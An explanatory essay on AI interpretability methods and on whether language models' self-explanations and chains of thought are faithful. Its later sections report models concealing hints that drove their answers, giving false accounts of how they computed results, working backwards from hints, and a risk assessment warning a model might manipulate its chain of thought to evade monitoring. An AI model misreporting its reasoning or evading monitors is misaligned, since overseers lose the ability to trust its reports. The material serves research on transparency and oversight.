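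The value of a good score depends on which passages the test compares. A feature for "places with beaches" might pass as a feature for Australia if the test compares texts about Australia with random ones, so texts about New Zealand would make a better comparison. The survey adds that the controls must fit the claim. A feature for the past tense should respond to both "walked" and "sang", but a feature for the word "walked" need not respond to a synonym.

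The scores can also be misleading. Heap and colleagues, whose work the survey discusses, compared trained networks with networks whose weights were random, and found that features from both had similar average interpretability scores in several of the settings they tested. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a high average score does not show that the features reflect anything a model learned.

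### Changing a feature

A correct label for what activates a feature does not show that the model uses the feature. The survey gives the example of a sentiment feature, which might predict whether a text is positive, allow researchers to make the model's writing more positive, or play a part in how the model itself classifies sentiment. Each possibility needs a separate test.

To test whether a feature contributes to an output, researchers subtract its pattern from the model's activations, or add more of it, and then run the remaining layers. If the "Australia" feature contributed to the 0.20 for Sydney, removing it should lower the odds of Sydney against Paris. Adding a feature gives weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because adding enough of it might produce text about Australia even if the feature played no part in the original answer.

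*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku identified Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an internal step that represented Texas, which the question does not name, and they could manipulate it. If the step does represent Texas, replacing Texas with California there should change the answer to Sacramento, so people can check the label.

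### Attribution graphs

To explain an output, researchers also need to know how features affect one another. An attribution graph maps these effects for one prompt and one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) first replaces the network's neurons with the features of a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input. Its training objective also combines a reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained transcoders with up to 30 million features.

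The size of each arrow in the graph is the activity of the feature it starts from, multiplied by a weight. For example, if a feature has an activity of 2 and the arrow has a weight of 0.5, the arrow adds 1 to the next feature's input. The sum of the incoming arrows determines whether and how strongly that next feature becomes active.

In one example, a small 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path went through features for writing that word's first letter in the right position to a feature for writing "DAG". To check their graphs, the researchers changed features in the original model and compared the effects with those expected from the graphs. The results generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

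The method leaves out part of the computation at every stage:

| Step | What the account loses |
|---|---|
| Replacing neurons with transcoder features | The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original for only 50% of test prompts |
| Adding corrections so that the output matches exactly | The corrections appear in the graph, but nothing explains them |
| Holding attention fixed | The graph shows what information moves between tokens, but not why |
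| Removing the less important features | The graph shrinks to about a tenth of its size and explains 20% less of the behaviour |

The 50 percent figure comes from a fairly hard test, because the researchers left out tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence. The treatment of attention may be a more serious gap. "National" had almost no influence in the graph for "DAG", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a method for explaining attention in terms of features.

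Even a reduced graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group similar features by hand to make it readable. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, reports that graphs gave satisfying insight for only about 25 percent of prompts.

### Describing activations in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method that describes activations in text instead of using a list of features. The method trains two copies of a language model. One receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

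The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 is perfect. The descriptions scored 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, so they did not capture 20 to 40 percent of the variation in activations at the one layer they covered.

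This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code in which the order of the bullet points carried information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that they relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

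A bigger problem was that the descriptions often made false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training did not reduce them. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text, but they had no such check for claims about the model's internal state, which are the ones people want the method for.

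Interventions provide some evidence about what a model's activations mean. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit", and a text description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They then reconstructed an activation from each version of the description and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

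The edit may simply have pushed the model towards the word "mouse". Another experiment is harder to explain this way. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without adding any number, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

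The method can also give researchers leads to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. They confirmed this by finding such examples in the data.

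A further objection is that a description can distinguish one activation from another without revealing how the network computed that activation or what later layers do with it, as the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sums up. An attribution graph gives a partial account of both. The description also comes from a large language model that is as opaque as the one it describes.

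### A return to single neurons

All of these methods study something other than the network's own neurons, because researchers had found neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence. He and others had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

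In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations each time they ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters. The model's average prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of what the neurons contributed to predicting ordinary text therefore came from a small share of strong activations, although an average can hide larger increases in error on rare tasks.

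AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time. This was an easy test because the comparison was with random text.

A more demanding test measured how well a description could stand in for the neuron. Switching off a neuron damages the model's predictions. The researchers replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description alone, and this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The other 27 percent roughly measures what the descriptions left out about the strong activations only.

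In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in a Llama model responded to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the apostle. An automatic description based on what activated the neuron did not mention "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

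These results weaken the argument that researchers must break a network into new features before they can study it, but a model's answers are still not easy to explain. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so even a perfect label for one neuron would explain only a small part of an answer.

Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's contribution using the Jacobian lens, a recent tool that shows which words the activity at an intermediate layer makes more likely. It averages, over many tokens, how small changes at that layer affect the model's later activity. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate average for each and largely discards the groups that give poor results. They report that this version finds the intermediate steps in a model's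 reasoning more reliably, but ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted from breaking whole models into interpretable parts towards work that could soon improve safety, such as detecting unwanted behaviour and tracing its causes. A partial account of a model can be enough for these purposes if it covers the parts relevant to the behaviour.

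### Varying one latent variable at a time

Some image generators have far fewer internal quantities to interpret. A variational autoencoder compresses each training picture into a short list of latent variables and learns to rebuild the picture from them. Training also keeps the latent variables close to a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To make a new picture, the software draws a random number for each variable and feeds these numbers to the decoder, the second half of the network.

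One way to find out what a variable does is to change it while holding the others fixed. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Explaining Latent Representations of Generative Models with Large Multimodal Models*, using three types of variational autoencoder and three sets of simple pictures, such as handwritten digits and coloured shapes. Each model had six latent variables. The researchers moved one at a time from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.6, which gave a row of 11 pictures. They counted a variable as interpretable if a person could see a clear pattern in the row, such as the floor gradually changing colour.

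They then tried to automate the judgement. GPT-4-vision, a model that handles text and images, described each row several times. If the descriptions were similar enough, the software displayed the one closest to the others. Otherwise it displayed "No clear explanation". With the best similarity threshold, the software never offered an explanation where people had seen no pattern, and it offered one for 93.9 percent of the variables where they had.

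Those figures fit 46 out of 49 variables. Three models and three datasets, with six variables for each combination, would give 54 variables in total. That would leave only five without a clear pattern, which is too few for a convincing test. The researchers also appear to have chosen the threshold using the same variables. Consistent descriptions can also be wrong. In one case, GPT-4-vision described a change in the angle of a wall as a change in the background colour. When a variable changed two things at once, GPT-4-vision typically mentioned only one.

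A pattern in one row of images may not show what a variable means, because the same variable might enlarge a square but rotate an oval. *LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) therefore generates several rows with different values for the other variables and checks whether the pattern stays the same. It also extends the approach to diffusion models by shifting the latent variables along a chosen direction instead of changing one number.

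### Why the pictures cannot fix the meanings

Even a complete record of a generator's pictures would not determine what its latent variables mean. Suppose a generator *g* turns a list of latent variables *z* into a picture, and *z* comes from a standard normal distribution. The probability density at a point *z* is proportional to

e^(−‖*z*‖²/2)

so it depends only on the point's distance from the origin. A rotation *R* leaves all such distances unchanged. The rotated variables *u* = *Rz* therefore have exactly the same distribution as *z*.

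Now build a second generator, *h*, which undoes the rotation and then does what *g* did:

*h*(*u*) = *g*(*R*⁻¹*u*)

For every *z*, the second generator turns *u* = *Rz* into *g*(*R*⁻¹*Rz*) = *g*(*z*), the same picture the first generator makes from *z*. Since *u* and *z* have the same distribution, both generators produce every possible picture with the same probability, even though their axes have different meanings.

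Take a generator that draws a disc with

size = 10 + 2*z*₁ and brightness = 50 + 10*z*₂

Rotating the variables by 45 degrees gives a second generator with

size = 10 + 1.41(*u*₁ − *u*₂) and brightness = 50 + 7.07(*u*₁ + *u*₂)

In the first generator, *z*₁ sets the disc's size and *z*₂ sets its brightness. In the second, raising *u*₁ makes the disc larger and brighter, and raising *u*₂ makes it smaller and brighter. Nobody could tell which generator had drawn a set of discs, however many they saw. People would also see a clear pattern in both generators' variables, so the second generator's variables would count as interpretable in Zhu and colleagues' test.

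*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives this argument for models whose output is a weighted sum of the latent variables plus noise. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, meaning that different internal settings fit the data equally well.

Despite this argument, labels for a particular trained model are not arbitrary. Someone with the second generator can vary *u*₁ and confirm that it changes both size and brightness. But this does not show that "larger and brighter" is a basic way in which discs differ, or that training the model again would produce the same axes.

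This problem affects neurons in a language model less, because the network applies a non-linear step to each neuron separately. Suppose the step replaces negative numbers with zero, so that (3, −1) becomes (3, 0). Rotating the original pair by 90 degrees first gives (1, 3), which the step leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the neurons' axes matter to the computation, unlike the axes of *z*.

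### What causal representation learning adds

Researchers can identify the latent axes only with an assumption or extra data that rules out rotated versions of them. Causal representation learning combines deep generative models with ideas from statistics and causal inference to find latent variables that correspond to real causes. Moran and Aragam describe several ways to do this.

One approach is to restrict how the latent variables affect the output. Researchers may assume, for example, that each variable has at least two "anchors", observed quantities that depend on that variable alone. For the discs, these might be two measurements of size and two of brightness. The first generator satisfies this assumption, but the second doesn't, because every measurement depends on both variables. The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder has a similar effect, since it is lower for some sets of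 axes than for others.

Another is to assume that the variables are independent but not normally distributed. If most values are close to zero and a few are very large, the points form a cross along the axes, and rotating the points visibly tilts the cross. Among independent variables, only normal ones with equal spread look the same from every angle.

The most distinctive addition is data from interventions. Suppose researchers have a second set of pictures, taken after someone turned up the lamp, and assume that this changed only one latent variable. In the first generator, *z*₂ rises by, say, 1. In the second, *u*₁ and *u*₂ would both have to rise by 0.71, which violates the assumption. Biologists get such data by switching off one gene at a time and recording how the activity of other genes changes. For pictures, researchers can use images of cells before and after treatment with a drug,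 or photographs that they have rotated or recoloured.

Causal representation learning also allows latent variables to influence each other and tries to recover the direction of that influence. If one biological process drives another, a model that forces them to be independent will misrepresent both.

The result is reliable only if the assumptions hold. For example, a drug may affect several processes at once without the researchers knowing. Even when the assumptions hold, the mathematics typically doesn't determine the order of the axes and never provides labels for them. Someone who knows the subject still has to recognise that an axis represents, say, brightness, and test that label as they would test one for a feature in a language model.

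### Mechanism and meaning in the same field

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) divides mechanistic interpretability into two kinds of work. Semantic interpretation is the study of what a network represents, and it includes labelling features. Algorithmic interpretation is the study of what operations the network performs on those representations, and it includes tracing circuits, the groups of connected features or neurons that carry out a task.

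This division closely matches the distinction between interpretability and explainability. A circuit describes the mechanism that led to an output. An attribution graph without labels would be like the bank's decision tree with coded column names. Labels serve the same purpose as the supplier's key, but no such key exists for a trained network, so researchers have to propose labels and test them.

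Despite its name, mechanistic interpretability involves labeling features as well as tracing their effects, and either can fail without the other. A graph may correctly show that one feature activates another even though both are mislabeled, and a correctly labeled feature may have no effect on the model's answer. Labels mainly help the theorists in Chalmers's definition of interpretability, rather than the people affected by a decision.

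### Generative interpretability

Labelling the parts of a finished network is difficult, so another approach is to build a network whose important steps have labels from the start. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes this. It defines a model as having generative interpretability if its computation passes through several checkpoints that are "semantically meaningful to humans natively" and "causally intervenable by construction". People must be able to read each checkpoint without a separate tool such as a sparse autoencoder, and changing a checkpoint's value must affect the computation that follows.

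Yang gives the example of a refund system with a checkpoint for the amount. If a customer asks for 80 dollars back and the neural part of the system misreads the message and enters 800, an auditor or a simple rule could correct the amount before the system pays. The amount can be checked because it has a fixed place and a known meaning, even though the neural part remains opaque.

Yang compares approaches by when people can read the model's states and where those states are:

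| Approach | When people can read the states | Where the states are |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees and other fully readable models | Before the model runs | Throughout the model |
| Neuro-symbolic models | While it runs | At several internal checkpoints |
| Concept bottleneck models | While it runs | In one internal layer of named concepts |
| Ordinary language models | While it runs | Only in the input and output |
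| Sparse autoencoders, circuits and other post hoc methods | After it has run | Outside the model |

Yang suggests neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, for the approach. One existing system, NLProlog, answers questions through readable proof steps and uses a neural network to determine whether two terms are similar enough for a step to apply.

Yang argues that at least several checkpoints are needed. A single one may show that something went wrong but not which step caused it. At the other extreme, making the entire network readable would require every direction in it to stand for one concept. The network would then lose the benefit of letting its patterns overlap slightly, which allows the number of concepts it can hold to grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

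The paper reports no experiments. Its main evidence against existing methods is a study in which Basu and colleagues found that interventions based on several post hoc tools could not reliably correct a language model's errors, even though the model's internal activity contained the right information. The mouse experiment, which worked about half the time, fits this finding. Yang's claim that post hoc methods can explain a model's behavior only after it happens is less convincing, because researchers can read activations while a model is still running, and Lindsey wants to use such monitoring during deployment. But Yang also objects, on practical grounds, that tools with enormous numbers of features take too many resources to build into a working system.

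Yang's theoretical argument that a model needs multiple checkpoints also has a gap. It relies on a proof that any efficiently computable function can be broken down into a network of simple steps, but people might not recognise those steps, and a trained model might not follow them. If most neurons in ordinary networks are already fairly readable, as the neuron results suggest, making a network more readable may also reduce its capacity less than Yang assumes.

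A checkpoint's name does not guarantee its meaning either. Suppose the refund system has a field called "item damaged", and the neural part has learned to fill in "yes" whenever a customer sounds angry. The field satisfies both parts of Yang's definition, because it is readable and changing it changes the refund. But an auditor would discover that its label is misleading only by testing it on new messages, such as polite complaints about broken goods. Information could also bypass the checkpoint. If the part that issues the payment reads the original message as well as the amount field, correcting the field might not fully correct the payment.

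Yang acknowledges three obstacles to building such models on the scale of today's language models. Nobody has a set of symbols broad enough for everything a language model can discuss. The Cyc project began building one by hand in the 1980s but did not achieve that breadth. Existing neuro-symbolic systems mostly follow a fixed series of steps designed for one task. Developers must also decide which knowledge to put into rules, because exact rules determine whether a line of code is valid, while similarity in meaning between two words is a matter of degree. A refund amount is easy to turn into a checkpoint because it is a single number that everyone understands the same way, but much of what people ask language models to write contains nothing comparable to check.

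## When a language model explains itself, what does its account show?

Few users of a language model see its activations. If they want to know why it gave an answer, they ask it, and it replies with a self-explanation, a statement of its reasons. These statements are usually fluent, which may be enough to meet a loose definition of explainability. In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, Herrera (2025) repeats a common one, under which an AI system is explainable if it gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its workings easy to follow. This definition does not explicitly require the reasons to be true, but Herrera lists faithfulness as a separate requirement and warns that language models can give convincing reasons that don't reflect how they reached their answers.

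In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. Its original rule gives one point for an abnormal heart trace, one for a raised level of troponin (a sign of heart damage) and half a point for being over 65, and subtracts one if the pain has a clear cause outside the heart. Patients with at least two points see the specialist that day. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and a raised troponin result takes the total to 2.5, so staff know exactly which fact qualified the patient.

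The clinic then adds a chat assistant. A doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed from raised to normal, and it replies that the answer depends on the overall picture. Staff cannot tell from this reply what would change the recommendation, even though it sounds sensible.

### Before and after the answer

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, can influence the answer because the model computes each new token from all the text so far. A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it, though it can affect later text, for example by leading the model to correct itself.

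Suppose a model answers "Sydney" and, when the user asks why, writes that Sydney is Australia's largest city. The explanation came after the answer, so it had no effect on it. The explanation could still be correct, because information about the city's size may have raised the probability of "Sydney" inside the network, but the user would need other evidence to know.

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before they answer, but the answer may not depend on what the model wrote. Researchers can test this by altering the text partway through and letting the model continue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, and found that its effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks. Even when an answer does depend on the reasoning, the reasoning may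 leave out whatever steered the model toward that answer.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and how it said it did. The model gave the sum without writing out any steps. Using attribution graphs, which trace how internal features affect one another, the researchers found two parallel routes. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit exactly. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, say, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model described the standard method of adding the digits in columns and carrying the 1.

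When someone asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding the units first and carrying the 1. That method is correct and easy to follow, but the researchers found that the network had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal way of doing it.

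When a language model worked out the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning was faithful to its internal computation, and researchers found internal features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When the user supplied a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

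A missing trace is weaker evidence against a model's account than a matching trace is for it, because the method captures only part of the computation. Even an account that matches can be incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found that the network got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, but also used a shortcut. The explanation "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would describe a real step but leave out the shortcut.

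### Planted hints

Researchers can also test a model's self-explanations without looking inside it, by planting a known influence. Chen, Benton and colleagues did this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) with the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added hints to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then measured how often a model's chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer.

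Young reports that when models used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, led models to use hints more often, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

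Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, some of them from late 2025 and early 2026. Young asked each of 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all suggesting the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the one a written hint suggested. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint.

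| What the hint claimed | Share of changed answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, rarely worked, so Young left it out of this comparison. The reasoning acknowledged 69.7 percent of the written hints overall. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used had little to do with the result.

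These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous judge. The scores also depend on how the reasoning is judged. A second procedure, which first searched the reasoning for keywords, gave 97.3 percent for the professor's opinion instead of 53.9. A model might write "the professor favours B, but I will work it out myself" and then argue for B. A keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement, even though the model wrote that it would not rely on the hint.

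A reader who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young concludes that models suppress their acknowledgement of the hint. But the prompt instructed them to select exactly one answer, so many final answers may have left out the hint because they gave few reasons at all.

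A model asked afterwards to justify its answer may not mention what influenced it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen models to explain answers they had given without writing a long chain of thought. When the user's stated opinion had changed the model's verdict on a moral question, the smaller model mentioned that opinion 1 percent of the time and the larger one never did. When a hint had changed the answer to an MMLU question, the smaller model mentioned the hint 9 percent of the time and the larger one 38 percent.

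Attributing every verdict to the hint would also be unfaithful. The researchers gave the moral questions and answers to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked it why the Qwen models had reached their verdicts. It attributed all of them to the user's opinion, including the half that the opinion had not changed.

Hint experiments are informative only if models sometimes adopt the hinted answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) expect these experiments to become uninformative as models improve. They cite Anthropic's statement in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful. The experiments were still informative for Young's models, which on average adopted the suggested answer in 20 to 45 percent of hinted runs.

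None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026. They also give a model no particular reason to hide anything, so good results would not establish how it reports its reasoning when it has an incentive to hide something. According to *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic warned in its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that, on covert side tasks, the model might do more than Claude Opus 4.6 to manipulate its chain of thought and evade monitoring.

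### Checking written reasoning against internal evidence

Hong and colleagues compared chains of thought with evidence from inside three small models (8 to 9 billion parameters). For every answer, they checked whether the written reasoning used a certain strategy and whether the network used it. To check the network, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from a weighted sum of a model's activations.

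They used three tasks:

- Two-step questions, such as who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse. The probe looked for the intermediate person, Justin Bieber.
- MMLU questions with a misleading hint. The probe looked for signs that the hint had influenced the answer.
- Multiplication of two-digit numbers with written working. To obtain examples for training the probe, the researchers altered one of the two partial products in the working. If the model's total changed to match, it had used the working. Otherwise, they assumed that it had recalled the answer directly.

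Let *a* be the share of answers where the writing and the probe both indicate the strategy, *b* the share where neither does, and *d* the share where they disagree. The agreement score is

½ × [2*a* / (2*a* + *d*) + 2*b* / (2*b* + *d*)]

and perfect agreement gives 1. For Qwen3-8B on the hint task, *a* was 3.7 percent, *b* 77.2 percent and *d* 19.1 percent. The writing and the probe agreed on 81 percent of answers, but mostly because the hint had no effect and the reasoning did not mention it. The two parts of the formula are 0.28 and 0.89, which average 0.59. The score therefore gives the rare cases where the hint mattered as much weight as the common ones where it didn't.

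The table shows the scores before training and after the best of three training methods.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.467 → 0.587 | 0.511 → 0.712 | 0.448 → 0.689 |
| Misleading hints | 0.595 → 0.689 | 0.586 → 0.707 | 0.574 → 0.729 |
| Multiplication | 0.587 → 0.692 | 0.590 → 0.678 | 0.759 → 0.870 |

Before training, in 32 to 54 percent of answers to two-step questions, the reasoning included an intermediate person or place that the probe could not find. Hong and colleagues infer that the models had reached these answers by a shortcut. But the prompt required an intermediate step every time, so a model that already had the answer still had to write down a step it had not needed. The probes also make mistakes. They were 83 to 91 percent accurate on new examples.

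The multiplication scores measure correct arithmetic as well as faithfulness. For 62 × 79, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote the partial products 558 and 4,340, then gave their total as 4,858 instead of 4,898. Hong and colleagues count this as unfaithful because the addition is wrong, even though the probe indicated that the model had used both numbers. The working could equally be a faithful record of an addition error. Cases of this type made up 26 percent of Llama's answers.

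In the simplest training method, the researchers sampled many answers from a model, kept those whose text matched the probe's result, and trained the model on them. The other two methods rewarded agreement with the probe as well as correct answers. The best method for each model and task raised the score by 25.5 percent on average. No method lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points on two-step questions or hints, and all raised it on multiplication.

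A model trained to agree with a probe might learn to satisfy the probe without becoming more faithful. The researchers checked for this with direct interventions. Among the multiplication answers that had moved towards agreement, altering a partial product changed the output 29 percent of the time before training and 72 percent afterwards, so the models had come to rely more on their written working. On the other two tasks, the effect of such interventions hardly changed, and training mainly changed what the models reported. For example, Qwen3-8B stopped naming intermediate steps that the probe could not detect.

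When Qwen3-8B wrote a long chain of thought first, it discussed the hint in about two thirds of its outputs, including many where the probe found no influence, and the agreement score fell to 0.352. Part of the drop is due to the judge, which counted any sign that the model had noticed the hint, even if the model rejected it. When the hint did drive the answer, the full output acknowledged it more than 90 percent of the time, but the final answer did so only 24 to 41 percent of the time. Young found a similar gap.

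### Predicting behaviour from a self-explanation

A model's explanation that misdescribes how it reached an answer may still help people predict what the model will do. Researchers measure this with counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who has read the explanation can predict the model's answers to related inputs.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For most pairs, the model read short descriptions and made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign. The cases came from real datasets, and in most tasks the two cases in a pair differed in no more than two facts. Five other language models used a model's answer to one case to predict its answer to the other, both with and without its explanation.

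If *p* is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *q* their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, for instance, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30 percent of the errors. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Perfect prediction was impossible because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have had a gain of only 78 percent, compared with 36 percent from its explanations.

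Some explanations failed badly, which the averages don't show. Depending on the model, 5 to 15 percent of explanations accompanied wrong predictions by all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

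An explanation may also help simply because it is a reasonable guess. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the three best models in each family.

| Family | With its own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
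| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage of self-explanations is consistent but small. Explanations from models with no access to the original computation provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit, so most of the gain is not evidence that self-explanations are faithful. The remaining advantage might not come from access to the computation either. A model that tends to weigh chest pain heavily may also tend to mention it when explaining a diagnosis, even with no record of how it reached that diagnosis.

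Mayne and colleagues describe the results of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* as positive too. Longer outputs are harder to predict. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped observers predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. They suggest that the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones.

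### Unexpected behaviour

People are especially likely to ask for an explanation when a model does something odd, and the evidence is less favourable in these cases. Karvonen and colleagues collected unexpected behaviour from several models, mainly in response to real users' prompts. An AI agent then edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways, sampled new responses and measured which edits changed how often the behaviour occurred.

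In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code that picks a random whole number. The function took two values, named "max" and "min", but used them in an unusual way. It picked a number from 0 to one less than "max", then added "min", so values of 10 and 2 gave a result from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described each step correctly but then gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The names evidently caused most of these errors, because after the agent renamed the values "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

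The researchers then gave other models a transcript and asked them to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Self-explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the predictions of any of the five models that read them. After training on the agent's findings, the two models wrote more specific explanations. These helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were often wrong.

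This is consistent with Mayne and colleagues' findings, because the tasks are very different. A heart disease case lists a handful of relevant facts, and an explanation only has to indicate which ones matter. In an ordinary conversation, almost any detail could have caused the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour that had surprised a capable model, so their sample was less likely to include easily explained cases.

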